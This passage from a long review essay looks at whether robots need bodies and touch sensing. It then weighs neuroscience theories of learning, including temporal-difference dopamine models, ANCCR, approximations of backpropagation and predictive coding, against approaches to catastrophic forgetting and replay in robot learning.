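Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the robot had an average success rate of 52%, with under nine hours of training data for most tasks. People steered the robot to produce that data, so the result doesn't test Brooks's prediction about learning from human video. But it does refute the stronger claim that a robot needs touch sensors for any delicate contact.

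The robot's body still limited what it could do. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, so it couldn't turn the shirt the right way out, and more data would not have changed that. It could peel an orange only with a tool, which broke the rules.

Helix 2.5 is closer to what Brooks doubted, because its pretraining used recordings of people. But handling toys, towels and duvets doesn't require much of the fingertips. Holson had already pointed out that a robot can fold laundry by opening and closing its hand, with precision of only a few centimetres.

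### What touch adds

Touch makes a large difference when a camera can't easily see the point of contact. In *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action Models* (2026), a robot succeeded at an insertion task 99% of the time with touch and 31% without it. When the part got stuck, the robot with touch tried new angles, while the one without it repeated nearly the same movement. *Dex-X* (2026) combined human video with simulated contact. Its robot picked up a cube in 28 of 30 attempts, but only 11 without touch and 14 without vision.

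Researchers have also begun to record touch from people. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that the average success rate on three tasks, including screwing in a light bulb, rose from 0% with no human demonstrations to 29% with 500 and 84% with 1,000. This supports Brooks's claim that video alone is the wrong data, but it also suggests that touch data may be easier to collect than he feared.

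*TouchWorld* (2026) describes a system close to the kind of learner he wanted. One part of the system divides a job into subtasks, and another uses touch to correct the planned movements as the robot makes them. Removing touch caused the biggest drop in performance across six tasks. Removing the correcting part especially hurt performance when a person disturbed the robot.

Other results are less favourable to Brooks. In *RoboTacDex* (2026), touch helped a humanoid's hand grip a cap but didn't raise its success rate, because the hand then got stuck. *SimpleTouch* (2026) averaged 77.5% without pretraining its policy on large amounts of touch data, while the best rival without such pretraining averaged 45.2%. That result makes the lack of a long tradition of recording touch seem less serious.

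A robot may not need touch sensors once it has finished training. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), a teacher policy with touch sensing was used to train a student policy that had only cameras. The student succeeded 77.5% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the teacher and 61.5% for an ordinary camera-only policy. This presumably works only where the camera can see some sign of the contact, so it wouldn't help with the bag. Most of these studies also tested tasks chosen because they depend on contact, so their results are weak evidence of how much touch would improve ordinary housework.

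Brooks has barely changed his mind. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He was still confident that companies were collecting the wrong data and learning the wrong thing, but less sure of a further argument that learning might be the wrong approach altogether. He also allowed that dexterity might improve markedly and still be pathetic, which makes the prediction hard to test. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he complained of "humanoid theater" filmed in tidy homes with wide walkways. Figure's test in 30 rented homes that September partly addressed this complaint, but it included no task as demanding as the match.

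### A robot arm that counts

A body might also help with learning that has little to do with dexterity. Children often point or use their fingers when they learn to count. In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi (2026) tested whether a robot would benefit from something similar.

They used a single robot arm with a camera on its wrist. The arm visited between one and ten balls in turn, recording an image and its joint positions at each. A convolutional network turned every image into 256 numbers, and a smaller network did the same for the angles of two joints. Both sets went into an LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next. It learned to give the final count and to predict the arm's joint positions, by minimising

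$$L = L_{\text{count}} + \lambda L_{\text{motor}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of the second task. For comparison, the researchers trained one network on the last image alone and another on the average of all the images. They also tried swapping joint positions between training examples, so that the arm data no longer matched the images. The table gives each network's accuracy after training on just 94 sequences, a tenth of the data.

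| What the network received | Without pretraining on photographs | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Images and matching joint positions | 90.1% | 96.8% |
| Images and shuffled joint positions | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| Last image only | 75.4% | 60.6% |
| Average of all images | 77.9% | 61.0% |

The paper emphasises the gap between 96.8% and 60.6%. But pretraining made the image-only networks worse, and the best of them reached 77.9%, so a fairer estimate of the gain is about 19 percentage points. With all 946 training sequences, the gap shrank to 2.4 points (100% against 97.6%).

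Shuffling made the network worse at predicting joint positions but hardly affected its counting. Shangguan and colleagues conclude that the arm data helped by giving the network a second task that shaped its learning, not by providing information about the balls. If so, the study supports the value of having a body, but not of having a human-shaped one. The arm had no fingers to count on, the network used only two of its joints, and it counted almost as well with the wrong joint positions.

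There is a simpler explanation, though. The arm recorded one image per ball, so a sequence with seven balls had seven steps. A network with a memory could find the answer by counting steps, without using the balls or the arm's movements at all. The image-only networks had no such memory. Averaging the images also hides the number of steps $T$, because

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t$$

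divides by it. The published comparisons don't include the same LSTM trained on images alone, which would separate the effect of the body from the effect of memory. Without that comparison, the study is weak evidence even for the value of having a body.

### One model in several bodies

Single models have controlled several different robots, which suggests that learning is not closely tied to one body. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded shirts on heavy industrial arms after learning to fold on much lighter ones. The company also supplied an earlier model, π0.6, to two other robot makers, Ultra and Weave. Ultra's robot packed customer orders for a full shift with 96.4% autonomy. Adding data from Weave's robots to the model's pretraining reduced missed grasps on those robots by 42% and human interventions by 50%.

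Given these results, Zador's controller may have been fragile because it had learned on only one simulated body. A model that trains on many bodies can apparently learn something they have in common.

Most of the robots that share these models have arms, cameras and simple grippers, and this similarity makes moving a skill between them much easier than moving one from a hand with thousands of receptors. The improvement from Weave's data also suggests that experience with a particular body still matters. And the companies are sharing trained policies, not findings about how brains learn. But if a skill as specific as folding a shirt can transfer to a robot with different arms, a general principle of learning probably can too.

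### How much body a learner needs

People who say that intelligence needs a body may mean either of two things. The weak claim is that having a body of some kind helps, because a learner benefits from sensing and acting in the world. The strong claim is that a machine needs a human-like body to acquire human-like skill.

Fellous and colleagues go further than the weak claim by supposing that general intelligence requires a body, though not necessarily a human one. They accept simulated bodies and mention the octopus as an animal with complex behaviour. Their main evidence is that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. This is thin evidence because those agents are all animals and share many other features.

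For physical skills, the weak claim has much better support. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned a standard vision-language model for Holson's challenges without pretraining it on robot data, and the model didn't succeed at any of them. Training on text and images was no substitute for experience of moving things. The touch experiments also support the weak claim.

The strong claim has less support. In simulation, the *Dex-X* robot performed about equally well whether its sensors measured force in three dimensions, measured only the strength of the force, or just registered contact. It benefited from touch without anything like the variety of receptors in a human fingertip. Engineers are also moving away from copies of the human hand. According to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026), hands with everything packed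 into a human shape tend to be fragile, expensive or both, and for now suit only research and demonstrations.

Brooks doesn't defend the strong claim either. He expects successful "humanoids" to have wheels, and often two-fingered grippers or suction cups. He is arguing against companies that promise to replace human workers without changing the work. A human-like hand is most likely to matter in jobs that people do by feel, such as sorting several small parts in one palm. It could also matter if a robot has to make human-like mistakes, since many of those come from the limits of human fingers.

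Engineers who want to borrow a finding about the brain can ask which parts of the body it depends on. The fly's motion detector needs a delay that suits the spacing of the robot's camera pixels. The handover from slow learning to a fast reflex depends much less on the body, because it needs only a measurable error and a setting to adjust. But a method based on how people learn to grip will probably need some way to detect that an object has begun to slip.

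## How well neuroscience knows how brains learn

Even a principle that works in any body is worth copying only if it is true of brains and specific enough to program. The neuroscientist David Marr argued that people can understand a machine at three levels, which are its purpose, its algorithm and its hardware. A cash register's purpose is to add up prices. It might add in decimal or in binary, and it might do either with cogs or with a chip. Neuroscientists can be sure of a circuit's purpose while still arguing about its algorithm, or know its cells in detail without knowing what they compute.

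Arguments about brain-like robots often involve dopamine and credit assignment. Many neuroscientists think dopamine signals reward prediction error. Neuroscientists have also proposed several ways brains might solve credit assignment, the problem of working out which connections in a network should change to improve the outcome.

### The temporal-difference rule

In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that one signal reliably predicted an important event. When he then added a second signal to the first, the rats learned almost nothing about it, although both signals came equally close in time to the event. Psychologists call this blocking. It suggested that animals learn from an outcome only if they didn't already expect it (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*).

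Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into an equation in 1972, but it treated each trial as a single event with no time inside it. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended it to predictions that change from moment to moment. Their temporal-difference rule gives every situation, or state $s$, a value $V(s)$, which is the discounted total of the reward the learner expects from there on. When the learner moves from $s$ to the next state $s'$ and receives a reward $r$, the prediction error and the correction are

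$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

Suppose a cue C leads to a state D, and D leads to a reward of 1. All values start at zero, $\gamma$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the learner updates each value as the step occurs.

| Trial | Error from C to D | V(C) afterwards | Error at the reward | V(D) afterwards |
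|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

On the first trial C gains nothing, because D still has no value when the learner gets there. On the second trial D has a value of 0.5, so C gains value before the reward arrives. Over many trials the value spreads back to the earliest event that predicts the reward.

Eventually both values approach 1 and the reward causes no error. The cue is still unexpected, so expected reward jumps from 0 to 1 when it appears, and the error now occurs at the cue. If the reward does not arrive, the error is $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$.

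### What the monkeys' neurons did

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in macaques fired more when an unexpected reward or a reward-predicting cue appeared, kept their usual rate when a fully expected reward arrived, and fired less when an expected reward didn't arrive. Dudhabhate and Costa report that between 55% and 80% of the recorded neurons fitted this pattern, and they rank it among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a multi-step task in which monkeys' dopamine responses closely followed the size of the predicted error.

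In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether dopamine causes learning, which a match between a recording and an equation can't show. They repeated Kamin's design in rats whose dopamine neurons they could switch on with light. When the researchers switched on these neurons as the expected reward arrived, the rats learned about the added signal, which they otherwise would not have. Other researchers found that briefly silencing dopamine neurons had the effect of a disappointing outcome.

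These recordings are impressive evidence about brains, but Sutton and Barto had already developed temporal-difference learning independently of such recordings, from the psychology of animal learning. The algorithm therefore counts as a transfer from research on behaviour. Robots already benefit from it, since the methods engineers commonly use to train walking controllers learn values with a version of it.

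### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

The basic rule learns only an average. In 2020 a team from DeepMind and Harvard, led by Will Dabney, proposed that dopamine neurons together represent the whole range of possible rewards. In this distributional version, each neuron $i$ has its own prediction and gives different weights to good and bad surprises. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* gives the rule as

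$$V_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} V_i + \alpha_i^{+}\,\delta_i & \text{if } \delta_i > 0\\ V_i + \alpha_i^{-}\,\delta_i & \text{if } \delta_i < 0\end{cases}$$

If a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability, the ups and downs balance at

$$V_i = 10\,\frac{\alpha_i^{+}}{\alpha_i^{+} + \alpha_i^{-}}$$

If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10, a neuron that gives good surprises three times the weight of bad ones settles on a prediction of 7.5, and one with the opposite bias settles on 2.5. If the reward were always 5, both would predict 5. The spread of predictions therefore distinguishes a gamble from a safe option with the same average, which would be useful to a robot choosing between a slow route and a fast one that occasionally ends in a fall.

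The team's recordings from mice supported the idea. According to *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, the neurons differed in how large a reward had to be before they signaled a good surprise, and in how strongly they weighted good and bad surprises. These two differences were correlated, as the theory requires, and the researchers could reconstruct the range of rewards from the neurons' activity. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in single neurons of the primate cortex, and notes that the method also improves artificial agents.

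AI researchers published distributional methods in 2017, three years before the dopamine evidence. The brain data made an existing algorithm more interesting, which is the role Gershman recommended for neuroscience.

### What prediction error leaves out

Other findings are harder to reconcile with the simple theory that dopamine signals reward prediction errors. Dopamine neurons that project to different parts of the brain behave differently, and many show nothing like a reward prediction error. Some respond when an animal gets a different reward of equal value, such as another flavour. Dopamine also affects learning when there is no reward. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats were learning which events go together. The simple theory implies that the preceding cues should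 have become valuable in themselves. They didn't, and the rats instead learned which event each cue predicted.

Dudhabhate and Costa think that some of these results only require extending the theory, for example by having different neurons track different values in parallel. The standard rule can explain why dopamine climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward, which seemed to contradict the theory in 2013, if value rises more and more steeply near the goal. They don't expect every exception to be explained this way, and suspect that the field will soon either greatly improve the theory or abandon it.

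### Learning backwards from the reward

The most direct challenge came from a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals learn mainly by looking back. An animal that has just found sugar checks its memory for what came before, which is easier than predicting the consequences of everything it sees and hears. It can then work out a forward prediction with Bayes' rule:

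$$P(\text{reward}\mid\text{cue}) = P(\text{cue}\mid\text{reward})\,\frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}$$

Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and sugar arrives 10 times, always after the tone. The tone then preceded 100% of the rewards. Multiplying that by the ratio of rewards to tones, 0.1, gives a 10% chance that a tone brings sugar. In the full model, ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

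Jeong and colleagues devised eleven tests for which the two theories made different predictions, and measured dopamine in the mouse nucleus accumbens, where the evidence for prediction error had been strongest. The results of all eleven fit ANCCR better than the temporal-difference rule with its usual assumptions.

| Experiment | Expected from prediction error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mice that have never had sugar water get it at random times | The dopamine response starts high and shrinks a little | The response grew in every mouse |
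| The wait between tone and sugar rises from 3 to 9 seconds | The response to the tone falls | No significant change |
| The tone stops bringing sugar | The response to the tone fades as the mice stop licking | The response continued well after the licking stopped |
| Another tone sounds while a mouse is waiting for its sugar | Dopamine dips | Dopamine rose, but less than usual |
| Light suppresses dopamine from the second of two cues until the reward | The mice don't learn | Every mouse learned |

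The weak point of these tests is their reliance on the "usual assumptions". The temporal-difference rule works on states, and nobody can observe which states a mouse uses. Jeong and colleagues admit that the rule might fit their data with some unknown set of states. They also regard this as a fault in the theory, because a theory is very hard to refute if its states can be chosen freely.

### Two laboratories, two answers

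In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), Qian, Burrell and colleagues at Harvard showed how much the choice of states matters. They taught mice that one odour brought water 75% of the time. Some mice then got extra water without warning between trials, while others got the same extra water after a different odour. Both groups had the same chance of getting water after the original odour, and the same share of their water came after that odour. Yet the mice that got unannounced water licked less in response to the original odour, and their dopamine response to it fell sharply. In the other group, licking didn't change and the dopamine response fell much less.

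ANCCR didn't predict this difference. The temporal-difference rule can explain it if the time between trials also has a value. When an odour appears, the error is roughly the value of the odour minus the value of waiting. Say these start at 0.7 and 0.2, which gives an error of 0.5. Unannounced water might raise the value of waiting to 0.5 and cut the error to 0.2. Announced water is always at least one odour away, so it might raise the value of waiting only to 0.3, leaving an error of 0.4. (The values are illustrative.)

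The model's predictions depended on which states it was given. With no states between trials, it predicted no change in either group. With a perfect clock, it predicted nearly the same drop in both. It fitted best when the simulated mouse was unsure how soon the next trial would start. This supports the temporal-difference rule, but it also illustrates Jeong and colleagues' complaint, since the rule predicted very little until someone chose the states. Qian and colleagues partly answered that complaint by training small networks on only the odours and rewards, and the networks developed similar states by themselves. They still say that how brains learn such states is poorly understood. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on the work, presents it as reaffirming the standard theory.

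Another Harvard experiment looked for the subtraction in the circuit itself. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, used light to drive one type of neuron in the nucleus accumbens in seven patterns. Dopamine rose when the activity began, dipped when it ended, and generally followed

$$\delta(t) = \frac{dV}{dt} + \ln(\gamma)\,V(t)$$

with the neurons' activity as $V$. This is the temporal-difference rule in continuous time, without a reward. It is good evidence that the circuit can compute the right quantity, though most of the experiments used artificial stimulation.

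Campbell and colleagues also estimated the discount factor, at 0.53 per second. One earlier study had found 0.56 and another about 0.9. A reward five seconds away is worth 4% of its full value at 0.53, and 59% at 0.9. Household chores take robots minutes, so with either factor, a reward for finishing would be worth almost nothing at the start. Engineers who borrow the rule should therefore choose their own discount factor.

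The San Francisco laboratory replied with two more studies. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, gave mice a tone followed by sugar either about once a minute or once every ten minutes. The first group needed 94 pairings to learn and the second needed 8.8, so the total training time was about the same. Giving mice six pairings a day at one-minute spacing didn't speed up learning, so the number of pairings per day didn't explain the difference. When only half the tones brought sugar, which doubled the time between rewards, the mice needed about half as many rewards. This proportional relationship didn't hold at one reward an hour, when mice needed 3.6 pairings instead of the predicted 1.3.

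ANCCR predicts this because it updates its backward-looking memory only when a reward arrives, and each update covers all the time since the last one. The temporal-difference model that Burke and colleagues tested did not fit the results. They could improve it by making the learning rate proportional to the time between rewards, but they had no independent reason to do so.

The finding has a drawback for robots. The rule that lets a mouse learn from nine pairings also means that a mouse given 50 rewards an hour learns no more in that hour than one given six. An engineer might copy the extra weight that mice give to rare events, but would not want a robot that wastes most of its practice when practice is plentiful.

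In the other study, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026), researchers taught mice that sugar followed each of two tones half the time. When the researchers then played tone A without sugar until the mice ignored it, the mice relearned it within a few trials once the sugar returned, so the memory had survived. But when the mice also received sugar after tone B during this period, they relearned tone A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. Sugar had this effect even when it came more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to tone A. Suppressing dopamine at the moment of reward protected the memory. None of the prediction-error models the researchers tried, including a network of the kind Qian and colleagues had used, explained all of these results.

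The two laboratories have produced most of the recent evidence, and each has results that the other's model doesn't explain. The mice in these experiments are held still while they lick for sugar or water, so neither theory has been tested on an animal learning something as complicated as making a bed.

### Why brains seem unable to run backpropagation

Qian and colleagues' networks learned their states by backpropagation, the method that trains nearly all artificial networks, including VLAs. A burst of dopamine can't replace backpropagation because it reaches a huge number of synapses (the connections between neurons) at once. It can mark an outcome as better than expected, but it can't indicate which synapses contributed to that outcome. Dopamine may carry a separate signal for each pathway, which is still much less specific than one for each synapse. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching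 signals for individual learning trajectories* found that dopamine in one part of the striatum fitted an error based on the stimulus alone, instead of on everything that predicted the reward.

To see how backpropagation works out each weight's share of an error, take a chain with one input $x = 1$, one hidden unit $h = w_1 x$ and one output $y = w_2 h$. With $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 2$, the output is 1. If it should have been 2, the error $e$ is 1, and the corrections are

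$$\Delta w_2 = \eta\,e\,h, \qquad \Delta w_1 = \eta\,e\,w_2\,x$$

With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1, $w_2$ rises by 0.05 and $w_1$ by 0.2, and the output improves to about 1.44. In a network with many layers, the same calculation passes errors back one layer at a time:

$$e_l = \left(W_{l+1}^{\top}\, e_{l+1}\right) \odot f'(a_l)$$

Here $W_{l+1}$ holds the weights leading to the next layer, $a_l$ is the input to the units in layer $l$, and $f'$ measures how strongly those units respond to a small change in input.

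The correction to $w_1$ depends on $w_2$, which a computer can look up. A synapse in the brain has no obvious access to the strength of a synapse further along. Signals travel one way along a nerve fibre, so exact backpropagation would need a second set of connections running backwards, with strengths that always matched the forward ones. Researchers have not found such connections.

Timing is also a problem. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* notes that a standard network first computes its output, then stores the activity of every unit while it calculates the corrections. Brains are not known to pause for this. Learning signals in a living brain also strongly affect what neurons do, whereas errors in standard backpropagation leave the units' activity unchanged. The paper proposes a model cortex that learns continuously, and shows that a brain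 could approximate backpropagation. It leaves open whether real brains do, but lists measurements that experimenters could use to distinguish the model from its rivals.

### Approximate feedback

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the backward connections don't have to match the forward ones. They replaced $W^{\top}$ in the formula with fixed random numbers, and the network still learned. The forward weights gradually came into rough agreement with the random ones, so the errors sent backward began to change the weights in useful directions.

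This works well on small problems such as recognising handwritten digits. But in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that it and several related methods did far worse than backpropagation on a large collection of photographs. Later versions in which the backward connections also learn have closed much of the gap. It is still not known whether brains do anything similar.

Some evidence suggests that individual neurons receive their own teaching signals. In work first reported in 2023, Valerio Francioni and colleagues let mice control a display through the activity of a few neurons in the cortex, some of which had to become more active and others less. Signals in the neurons' outer branches differed between the two groups, a difference that a signal broadcast to all of them, such as dopamine, couldn't easily produce. This suggests that the cortex has some form of directed feedback, but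 the experiment doesn't show how the cortex calculates the feedback or how far back it reaches.

### Predictive coding and prospective configuration

Predictive coding offers another answer. In this theory, each level of the brain predicts the activity of a neighbouring level, and the connections pass on only the errors. Written for a network in which layer $l-1$ predicts layer $l$, the total error is

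$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_l \left\lVert x_l - W_l\,f(x_{l-1}) \right\rVert^2$$

where $x_l$ is the activity of layer $l$. First the activities adjust to make $E$ as small as possible. Then each weight changes in proportion to the error at one end of the connection and the activity at the other, so a synapse needs only information that is available nearby. Under some conditions the resulting changes closely match those of backpropagation.

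In 2012, Georg Keller and colleagues had mice run through a virtual corridor and briefly froze the scene while the mice were running. Some neurons in the visual cortex responded strongly to the mismatch. This fits predictive coding, as do cells in the eye that respond to departures from an expected pattern. But many neurons respond less to anything that repeats, so their response to something new can be strong by comparison without any prediction having failed. And even if the brain does register surprises, it may not use them to assign credit in the way the equation describes.

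Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that the settling step makes such networks learn differently from backpropagation, and often better. The network first finds the activity it should have after learning, then changes its weights to make that activity permanent, a process they call prospective configuration.

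In one of their examples, a bear expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river. One day its ear is injured, so it smells the salmon but doesn't hear the water. It should lower its expectation of the sound and keep expecting the smell. Suppose the sight of the river activates one shared unit, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and all three weights are 1. Backpropagation reduces the weight from the shared unit to the sound, but also the weight from the river to the shared unit, which the smell prediction depends on too. By the time the expected sound has fallen to 0.85, the expected smell has fallen to 0.92.

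With prospective configuration, the shared unit's activity first settles at two thirds, a compromise between the river, the missing sound and the smell. At that level the smell is stronger than predicted, so its weight goes up and makes up for most of the loss. When the expected sound has fallen to 0.85, the expected smell is still 0.97. (The numbers come from working the equations with a learning rate of 0.2 for prospective configuration.)

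A robot that has to learn one thing without spoiling another would benefit from less interference of this kind. Song and colleagues report that their networks learned more efficiently than networks trained by backpropagation in several situations that animals face, and reproduced patterns from existing experiments on people and rats. This is indirect evidence, because nobody in those experiments watched neurons settle before their synapses changed. Settling also takes many steps for each example on an ordinary computer. *Neuronal Actin Remodeling and Its Role in Higher Nervous Activity* compares such networks to analogue devices, and a chip that settled physically might avoid much of this computation.

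### Synapses don't share one rule

Each of these proposals assumes a rule for changing synapses, and researchers keep finding more rules. In the classic one, the connection from one neuron to another tends to strengthen if the first fires a few milliseconds before the second, and to weaken if it fires just after. This timing window is only tens of milliseconds wide, too short to link most actions to their results.

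Dopamine can bridge a longer gap. A recently active synapse keeps a temporary trace $z$ that fades with a time constant $\tau$, and the weight changes only if dopamine arrives before the trace has gone:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -\frac{z}{\tau} + \text{recent activity}, \qquad \Delta w = \eta\,\delta\,z$$

Sho Yagishita and colleagues found in 2014 that dopamine strengthened a connection in slices of mouse striatum only if it arrived within about two seconds after the connection was active. Sutton and Barto's algorithms had already used a similar mechanism for decades, called an eligibility trace, which is a fading record of recent activity that determines what a later reward signal can change.

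The hippocampus, which stores memories of places and events, has a learning rule that works over seconds and doesn't need repetition. In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues reported that one long electrical event in a mouse's neuron could strengthen inputs active several seconds before or after it. The neuron then fired whenever the mouse returned to the place where the event had occurred. A mouse running at 20 centimetres a second covers 40 centimetres in two seconds but only 4 millimetres in 20 milliseconds, so this rule can link a much longer stretch of a route in one pass than a rule that works over milliseconds.

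The rules for strengthening synapses can differ even within one neuron. In 2025 William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama followed synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. Synapses on the branches near the surface of the brain strengthened when they were active at the same time as their neighbours, while those on the deeper branches strengthened when they were active at the same time as the neuron itself. When the researchers prevented the neuron from firing, only the synapses on the deeper branches could no longer strengthen.

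Fellous and colleagues add that some synapses change within seconds, others need minutes of activity, and others change only after hours, when the cell has made new proteins. An engineer looking for the brain's learning rule will therefore find several, with no account of how to combine them. Most artificial networks apply the same rule to every weight. It isn't known whether the brain's variety of rules makes it a better learner or is partly a way of coping with the limits of cells.

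### The level a robot builder needs

| | Purpose | Algorithm | Biological detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine and reward | Fairly settled for one major pathway: dopamine helps animals learn what leads to reward. Other pathways do other things. | Disputed. Temporal-difference learning and ANCCR each explain results that the other doesn't. | Rich but incomplete. The circuit in the nucleus accumbens is becoming clear, while the way brains form states is not. |
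| Credit assignment | Settled: a brain that learns has to change the right connections. | Open. There are several workable candidates, and no experiment has shown that the brain uses any one of them. | Researchers have measured many rules for single synapses, but don't know how they combine. |

A robot builder mostly needs the algorithm. A purpose such as "learn from surprises" doesn't specify what to predict, what to compare the prediction with or which weights to change. The biological detail is usually unnecessary, because a robot's computer doesn't have to use dopamine or grow new synapses. Designers of neuromorphic chips are an exception, because a learning rule that uses only nearby information could save the energy used to move data.

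Neuroscientists agree least at the level of the algorithm. This matters less to engineers than one might expect, because they already have working algorithms for both jobs. But nobody can yet justify a robot design by claiming that it learns the way the brain does.

The unsettled theories may still be useful as candidate learning methods for robots. ANCCR and prospective configuration are both precise enough to program, so an engineer can try them on a robot without waiting for neuroscientists to agree. If ANCCR helped a robot learn faster, it would still be useful for that robot even if the theory turned out to be wrong about mice.

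## Learning from little data and after deployment

Animals can learn from a few examples, and they keep learning throughout their lives while retaining most of what they know. Robots have been bad at both, so these two abilities would test whether a learning rule that the brain may use is worth programming into a robot. The NeuroAI workshop group argues that AI cannot learn from experience after deployment, and that the brain's memory systems show how to fix this. Engineers have found several ways around the problem, most of which draw little on how the brain works.

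### How a network loses a skill

Suppose a robot sets its grip force to $w_s + w_m$ for a mug and $w_s + w_e$ for an egg, where the weight $w_s$ is shared by all objects. A mug needs 10 newtons and an egg needs 2. All the weights start at zero, and training splits each correction equally between the two weights involved.

Practice on mugs brings $w_s$ and $w_m$ to 5 each. When the robot then first tries an egg, it uses 5 newtons, which is 3 too many, so training lowers $w_s$ to 3.5 and $w_e$ to −1.5. The eggs are now safe, but the force on a mug has dropped from the required 10 newtons to 8.5. Both objects would get the right force with $w_s$ at 4, $w_m$ at 6 and $w_e$ at −2, and training reaches these weights if the robot alternates between mugs and eggs.

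In this example the robot loses 15% of its grip on mugs. A large network uses most of its weights for every task, so training it on a new task can erase an old skill entirely, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA to hang a cup on a rack with a pair of real robot arms. After training on three more tasks, it scored zero on the cup task.

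### A fast memory and a slow one

Brains face the same difficulty, because a neuron takes part in many memories. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed complementary learning systems theory to explain how brains cope with it.

Large changes after one experience let a learner remember a single event, such as where somebody left the kettle this morning, while small changes let it average over many events and learn where people usually keep kettles. *Episodic looking* (2026) describes this as a conflict between generalising well and adapting quickly. According to the theory, the brain resolves this conflict by having a separate system for each.

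The hippocampus stores an episode after one or a few exposures, using only a small share of its cells for each. If every memory used a random 1% of the cells, two memories would share about 1% of their cells, whereas at 50% they would share half. The cortex changes slowly and learns what many episodes have in common. During sleep and rest, the hippocampus replays recent episodes, so the cortex can learn them a little at a time, mixed with older material, much as the robot alternates between mugs and eggs. Fellous and colleagues add that sleep also lets the brain discard what it is unlikely to need.

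Good evidence supports parts of this. In 1953, surgeons removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M. He kept many old memories but could form almost no lasting new ones. Wilson and McNaughton reported in 1994 that cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. In 2009, Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the bursts of activity that accompany this replay, and their rats learned a maze more slowly.

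But H.M. could still learn to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and he improved from day to day without remembering that he had practised. The theory is mainly about memories of events and facts, and folding a towel is closer to tracing the star. An artificial hippocampus might therefore help a household robot more with remembering where the towels are than with folding them.

### Where replay in machines came from

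Machine learning has its own version, experience replay, in which a program stores past experience and trains on samples of it alongside new data. Long-Ji Lin, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, published the method in 1992. He wanted robots to learn from each event more than once, because gathering experience takes time and can damage the robot.

Lin's paper came two years before Wilson and McNaughton's recordings, though there had been earlier hints of replay in rats. The theory was published in 1995, a year after the recordings, and drew on research into artificial networks. Psychologists had demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in these networks in 1989, and the 1995 paper's full title refers to their "successes and failures". When DeepMind used replay in 2015 to train a program to play Atari games, it called the method biologically inspired. The brain findings may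 well have encouraged people to use replay and try variations on it. Under the source test, though, the basic method is at best a weak case of transfer, because it existed before the recordings.

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, has a much better claim. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published it in 2017, citing studies of mice in which some of the synapses that grew during learning stayed enlarged while the animal learned other things. EWC imitates this by making important weights harder to change:

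$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

Here $F_i$ estimates how much the old tasks depend on weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. In the grip example, EWC would hold $w_s$ and $w_m$ near 5 and let $w_e$ fall towards −3, which also suits both objects.

### Plain replay against a brain-derived rule

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Huihan Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on two VLAs, each learning a sequence of simulated robot tasks. The table shows the average percentage-point drop in success on earlier tasks as the model learned later ones.

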